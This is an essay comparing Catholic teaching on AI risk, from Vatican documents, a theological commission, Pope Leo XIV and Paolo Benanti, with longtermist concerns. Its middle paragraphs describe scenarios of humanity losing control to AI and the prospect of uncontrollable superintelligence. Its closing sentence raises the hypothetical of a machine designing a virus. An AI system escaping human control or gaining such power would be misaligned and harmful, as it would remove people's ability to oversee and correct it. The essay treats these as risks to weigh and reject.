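None of the Catholic texts on AI discussed here estimates the risk of extinction or appeals to the number of people who may yet live. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (101–103) raises "existential risk" under the heading of warfare, immediately after discussing weapons that choose their own targets. It says researchers' fears for humanity's survival demand serious attention, but that the misuse of AI by malicious people is a more pressing concern. The reasoning in these paragraphs rests on the sanctity of life and the church's long-standing opposition to weapons that kill great numbers of civilians. It applies much better to an AI arms race than to a commercial system that nobody intended as a weapon.

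Two paragraphs later, the Vatican calls it idolatry to look to AI for meaning or to treat it as something greater than ourselves that can share our responsibilities. It warns that people who do this are really worshipping humanity and become enslaved to their own work.

The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (38–41) describes how people could lose control without any attack. They could let some of their own abilities weaken because machines can do the work, then ask AI to manage the problems it has caused, until they can no longer turn back. Economic and military events could also become too fast for anyone to govern. The commission thinks general AI is still far off, which many forecasters would dispute, but it criticises the race to build it for a lack of caution. It objects because it sees human beings as embodied, morally responsible and open to God, so that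 no system of calculation can replace them. Catholic Outlook notes that the pope is free to reject the commission's guidance.

Leo XIV, who speaks with more authority, worries about the people who control AI. He says that "alignment" with human values is not enough in paragraph 107 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, quoted in Ascension Press' *5 Key Paragraphs from Pope Leo XIV’s Magnifica Humanitas*. People must also be able to discuss openly which ethical framework a system follows and judge it by shared standards of social justice. Otherwise, he writes, "those who control AI will impose their own moral vision". A system that obeyed its owners perfectly might therefore still fail Leo's test. The Immanent Frame explains his call to "disarm AI" similarly, as a demand to give up the mentality of domination in the pursuit of commercial or geopolitical power.

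Leo argues here from justice and the common good, not from survival. Longtermists share part of his concern, since they also fear that a government could use AI to make its rule permanent.

Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who advises the Vatican on AI, makes the strictest demand, though in an opinion article, not a church document. In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, he calls the prospect of building uncontrollable systems "morally unacceptable". He opposes developing superintelligence without both a broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable and clear public consent. He appeals to human freedom and dignity, and wants people, not algorithms, to "chart the course of destiny". He would therefore presumably object to a superintelligence that governed the world well and harmed nobody, which some longtermists might welcome.

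Benanti's conditions don't depend on how many people may live in the future or on a precise estimate of the risk. But he also says that human intelligence has a "divine spark" that no algorithm can possess, and one reader worried that this could make people complacent. The reader replied that even if only humans have souls, nobody knows exactly what souls do, so we can't use their absence to set a limit on what AI could do, and a machine wouldn't need one to design a virus.
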